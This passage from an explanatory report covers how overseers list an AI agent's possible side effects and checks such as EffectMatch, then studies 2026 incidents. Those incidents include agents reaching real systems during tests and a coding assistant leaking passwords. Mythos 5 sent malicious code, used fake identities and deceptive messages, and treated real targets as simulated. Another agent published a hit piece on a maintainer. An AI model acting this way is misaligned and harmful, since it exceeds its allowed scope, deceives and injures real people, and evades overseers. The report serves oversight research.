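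The main argument for a general penalty on change is that designers cannot foresee every side effect. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea that mistook a sleeping woman's hair for dust and sucked it in. The problem of people lying on the floor emerged only after the product reached Asia. A penalty on change might discourage harm that no rule covers.

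However, such a penalty can discourage only changes that the comparison includes. *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2021) describes a robot that dirties a rug by pushing a box across it. If the robot's model includes the box but not the cleanliness of the rug, the dirt doesn't change the modeled state, so it adds nothing to the penalty. Somebody has to think of the rug first, which means listing variables instead of effects. Krakovna and colleagues relate this difficulty to the *frame problem*, described by McCarthy and Hayes in 1969, of how to specify everything that an action leaves unchanged.

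Including every variable doesn't solve this either. Lindner and colleagues point out that in a sensitive environment, almost any action changes many small details. A large *λ* stops the agent from acting, while a small one lets real side effects through. On an ordinary server, every command changes logs and timestamps, so an overseer needs a list of changes to ignore. If that list covers access logs, it also hides a request whose address contains ten characters of a customer's record.

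The baseline causes separate difficulties. Doing nothing is not a safe default for an agent driving a car on a motorway. Even where it is safe, the comparison can start from either of two points, and both can produce bad behaviour:

- **Doing nothing since the start of the task.** A robot earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls. It then puts the vase back, because the vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing.
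- **Doing nothing since the previous step.** A robot opens the front door to go shopping, and wind through the open door will knock over a vase. Once the door is open, the broken vase is part of the baseline, so the robot has no incentive to close the door.

Krakovna and colleagues recommend the first option because it handles delayed effects better. Lindner and colleagues find both unsatisfactory and call for a new kind of baseline.

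In a live system, the overseer also can't observe what would have happened without the agent. If a colleague edits a customer's record while the invoice assistant is working, the before-and-after comparison shows both sets of changes. Agent-Diff avoids this by giving every run a private copy of the services. To work out which outside changes matter, the overseer has to understand the task. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that plans to publish a dataset it has read as valid. A routine audit and a failed validation both raise the dataset's version number, but only the failed validation makes publishing unsafe. The timing of the second snapshot also matters, because a distant reader may act on a comment weeks after the snapshot is taken.

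### Databases and file trees

State comparison is more useful in a closed system, where the overseer can know every variable and stop anyone else from changing it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Approved Actions*, built EffectMatch, which checks an agent's database changes before they become permanent. In their example, an agent marks invoice 4711 as paid:

1. The application states the approved result: the invoice changes from "pending" to "paid", and nothing else changes.
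2. EffectMatch checks every route by which the command could leave a lasting change. It must be able to observe or block each one, or it refuses to run the command. It also locks the relevant tables.
3. It runs the command in a *transaction*, a group of changes that the database can still cancel.
4. It compares the actual changes with the approved ones. Here, an automatic rule in the database has also added a notification, so EffectMatch cancels both changes.

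The locks largely remove the baseline problem, because nobody else can alter those tables in the meantime. Step 2 still requires a list of routes, but only for one database with a fixed configuration.

On three database tasks, the researchers made unchanged commands produce an extra row, a missing row or a wrong value. EffectMatch blocked all 27 faulty runs, while a checker that read only the commands accepted them all. On twelve business tasks, EffectMatch blocked all 117 runs with a wrong result and accepted all 36 ordinary runs. But someone has to work out the approved result beforehand. For a larger test of 206 tasks, the researchers used saved results from correct runs, which an overseer wouldn't have for a new task.

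EffectMatch can do less when an outside service can't hold a change for inspection. For example, if a payment request may already have gone through, EffectMatch can only check the available evidence, record a mismatch or an unknown result, and stop later steps that depend on the payment.

An overseer can also compare a whole folder of files with a saved copy, and can use that copy to undo damage, as Caper does by restoring its snapshot. *Planarian* (2026), a design for saving and restoring the state that an agent changes, treats such recovery as essential because an agent can break a working system before its user notices. It also calls for managing remote state. A copy of the folder doesn't include that state, so comparing folders would not reveal that a tool had secretly uploaded a document.

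## Incidents that revealed an unlisted effect

In 2026 several overseers learned from incidents that their agents could affect more than they had thought. Few had written a channel inventory, but all had made assumptions about what their agents could reach. The cases below follow the order of the four lists: interfaces, flows, effects and consequences.

### A network connection nobody knew about

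AI companies test whether their models can break into computer systems, usually on a simulated network. In four such tests of Claude models, the overseers believed the agent had no internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that a misconfiguration had connected the agents to the open internet, where they gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The same outside partner had built all the evaluations.

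The list of interfaces was wrong, and Claude had been given the same list. Its instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, so if it accepted this, it had a reason to treat a stranger's server as part of the exercise. A monitor at the machine's boundary could have recorded the outside connections regardless of what anyone believed about the configuration.

Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching roughly 141,000 old transcripts, and disclosed them on July 30. It used AI agents to speed up the search, but they missed a set of transcripts from runs that also turned out to have had internet access. Staff came across these transcripts in August while collecting material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January, which had gone unrecognised for about seven months.

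The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This is fairly reassuring, but the first scan could find only connections that left a recognisable trace in the transcript. Ji and colleagues' experiment with software flaws included four effects that never appeared in a tool's result.

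Anthropic notified the affected organisations and agreed to an independent investigation by METR. Anthropic gave METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allowed its employees to share confidential information.

### Passwords in a code review

Overseers of a coding assistant usually know that it reads configuration files, but they may not have considered what else those files contain. In *'I leaked secrets'*, an article for the news site TechRadar, Udinmwen (2026) described a routine code review in which an assistant couldn't find its configuration file. It instead collected all the machine's environment variables, the settings that programs read when they run, and leaked live passwords. Udinmwen also reported that a coding assistant admitted leaking passwords for production systems and access tokens for human-resources software after repeatedly reading entire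 configuration files over ten sessions.

The list of flows failed here because it had no entry for secrets leaving the machine through a code review, a task that needs no passwords. Takashita's inventory of a coding agent's tools already had an entry for reading secrets in the environment, so an overseer with a similar inventory would have known that the agent could read them.

Docker, which makes software for isolating programs, describes an ordinary way such flows can begin. A developer asks an agent to connect a program to an outside service. The agent opens the project's settings file to find the access key's name, and the same file contains the live key. An overseer who expected the agent to read only the key's name would have left the key itself off the list.

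Asking the assistant to admit leaks is a poor way to find them, because an agent may not recognise a leak or mention it. Udinmwen adds that agents lack institutional memory and ignore past warnings, so correcting the assistant in one session may not affect the next. Labelling the settings as secret in software outside the model, or keeping live passwords off the machine, would last longer. The evidence for this case is weaker than for the others because the examples may come from a vendor with a product to sell. TechRadar filed the article under NordLayer, a network-security company.

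### A test with known internet access

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, knew that its agents could reach the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) contrasts this with the company's own incidents, in which the access was accidental.

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran seven models a total of 122 times on two simulated networks to compare the networks. Each agent had to find a protected piece of data. AISI gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the models' maximum capabilities. Virtual machines separated the agents from the institute's other systems.

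In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious sequence, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project, created fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it, and sent deceptive messages to real people. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but judged that the margin had been narrow in several cases, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

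AISI's list of interfaces was correct. No agent tried to break out of its virtual machine, and all 19 actions went out over a connection that AISI had provided. Its list of effects was incomplete because AISI had not anticipated that agents would use the connection to act against real people. It had in effect listed the connection's intended use, downloading tools, instead of what the connection made possible.

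The institute had judged this risk acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit the judgment quickly enough as models improved. The results differed considerably by model:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 |
| The five others together | 44 | 0 |

The last row doesn't show that the five other models were safe. If each of their runs had carried the same 1-in-35 risk as GPT-5.6 Sol's, there would still have been about a 28% chance of seeing no such action in 44 runs. The difference between Mythos 5 and the rest is much too large to be due to chance, although the runs were not fully independent. An overseer who puts a new model into an unchanged harness can therefore keep the list of interfaces but has to reconsider the list of effects.

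The runs could influence one another through artifacts they left behind, so they were not independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts and material it had left there. Later agents found and used them. An inventory of a single run's channels would have had to include GitHub as a route to later runs.

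The unsanctioned actions began on July 25, but AISI's security team didn't notice them until July 28, when general monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through a network that hides where traffic comes from. Within an hour the team had stopped every run and isolated the machines. The alert was about how the data was travelling, not the code or the fake identities, so an agent that did the same things over an ordinary connection might have gone unnoticed for longer.

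In some runs, a faulty prompt made the behaviour more likely by leading the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the intended scope. The fault is only part of the explanation, because Mythos 5 also acted this way in runs where it had everything it needed. The behaviour was also more likely because AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone. Such instructions had not seemed necessary for models with alignment training.

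An instruction of that kind works only if the agent applies it to the people it is dealing with. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, ran simulated replications of the test. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models. An overseer therefore can't rely on the agent to distinguish real effects from simulated ones.

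AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind. By August it had also scanned around 40,000 old transcripts for earlier cases that nobody had noticed, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by October 1 the institute had tightened its controls on internet access, introduced real-time monitoring of tests, and reassessed how it designs them. It then resumed most of its testing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that AISI's cyber tests no longer have open internet access by default.

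Among these changes, the tighter network controls remove many possible effects at once, including some that nobody has thought of, while adding "contacts real people" to a list would cover only one. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, AISI (2026) says the aim is to prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

### A blog post about a volunteer

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026, an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun proposed a small performance improvement, and Shambaugh rejected it. Willison (2026) recounts that the agent responded with a link to a blog post it had written accusing Shambaugh of prejudice.

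The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. In an account that Longterm Wiki reproduces, the operator described a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on a sandboxed virtual machine with its own accounts, to stop the operator's personal data from leaking. The operator also switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing. These precautions protected the operator but not the people the agent dealt with.

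The agent had its own blog, so its ability to publish was plain, but no one could have listed all the consequences. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, his series of posts about the case, Shambaugh estimated, from comments he came across rather than a survey, that about a quarter sided with the agent. These comments generally appeared where people had linked directly to the agent's post, and less often where people had read his own account or the full discussion.

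Then the news site Ars Technica published an article about the case with quotations that Shambaugh had never written. His website blocks AI programs, and he guessed that a chatbot had invented the quotations when it couldn't open the page. Ars Technica took the article down and admitted that AI had fabricated the quotations. To predict this, the operator would have had to foresee the agent's post, Shambaugh's reply, the press coverage, and a different AI system's mistake, which no editor caught.

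Shambaugh left open whether a person had told the agent to attack him. One of his readers thought this very likely and argued that it matters. If the operator asked for the post, it was ordinary harassment with a new tool rather than an effect missing from the operator's list, although the false quotations would still have been unforeseen. Shambaugh had already argued that the danger is similar either way, because one person with a hundred agents could harass thousands of people and nobody could trace who was responsible.

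Shambaugh noticed at once because the agent had posted the link in the discussion he was managing. The operator, who could have stopped the agent, left it running for six days after the post and never explained why. No record connected the agent's account to its owner, so Shambaugh could only ask others to look for clues in the times when the agent had been active.

### What case reports can and cannot show

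A single incident that reveals an unlisted effect proves that the list was incomplete, just as the appearance of report.txt in the halting-problem example proves that it belongs on the list of files. Other overseers can then check their own lists for the same gap. But adding the missing entry doesn't show that the list is complete.

Case reports are much less useful for estimating how often lists fail. Each of these failures came to light in a way that could easily have gone differently:

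| Case | List that failed | How it came to light | How it might have stayed hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's tests | interfaces | Staff searched old transcripts | Nobody looks, or the transcript shows no outside address |
| Code review | flows | The assistant admitted it | The assistant doesn't mention it |
| AISI's test | effects | Monitoring flagged unusual traffic | The agent uses an ordinary connection |
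| Post about Shambaugh | consequences | The agent sent him the link | The agent publishes without telling him |

Companies notice some failures immediately. The Freedom of the Press Foundation describes how a developer's AI agent destroyed the live code and backups of PocketOS, a platform for car-rental businesses. But if the invoice assistant leaves a customer's record in a log file, the company's work continues as usual, and there may never be an incident to report.

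Suppose 10,000 companies use agents and four of them report an unlisted effect. If half of all failures become public, eight lists were incomplete, or 0.08%. If only one failure in a thousand becomes public, about 4,000 lists were incomplete, or 40%. Four reports are compatible with either rate, and collecting more wouldn't show which is right, because nobody reports that a list turned out to be complete.

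Even when overseers count everything they searched, the incident rate depends on what they treat as an opportunity to fail. Anthropic's first search found one incident for every 47,000 transcripts. Its wider search found one for every 120 million, mainly because it added many transcripts in which an incident was unlikely. In AISI's test, one run in 12 included an unsanctioned action, but the filters were off, the task was difficult and some prompts were faulty. AISI warned that so few events under specific conditions can't show how likely the behaviour is elsewhere.

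Leaks can be counted systematically when they end up in public. Docker cites a report by the security company GitGuardian, which found roughly 28.65 million new passwords, keys and similar secrets in public code on GitHub in 2025, 34% more than the year before. Code written with AI assistance leaked them at about twice the overall rate. This doesn't prove that the assistants caused the difference, since the people who use them may work on different projects or have less experience. The count also covers only public code on GitHub, and nobody can scan private mailboxes, log files and web-server records in the same way.
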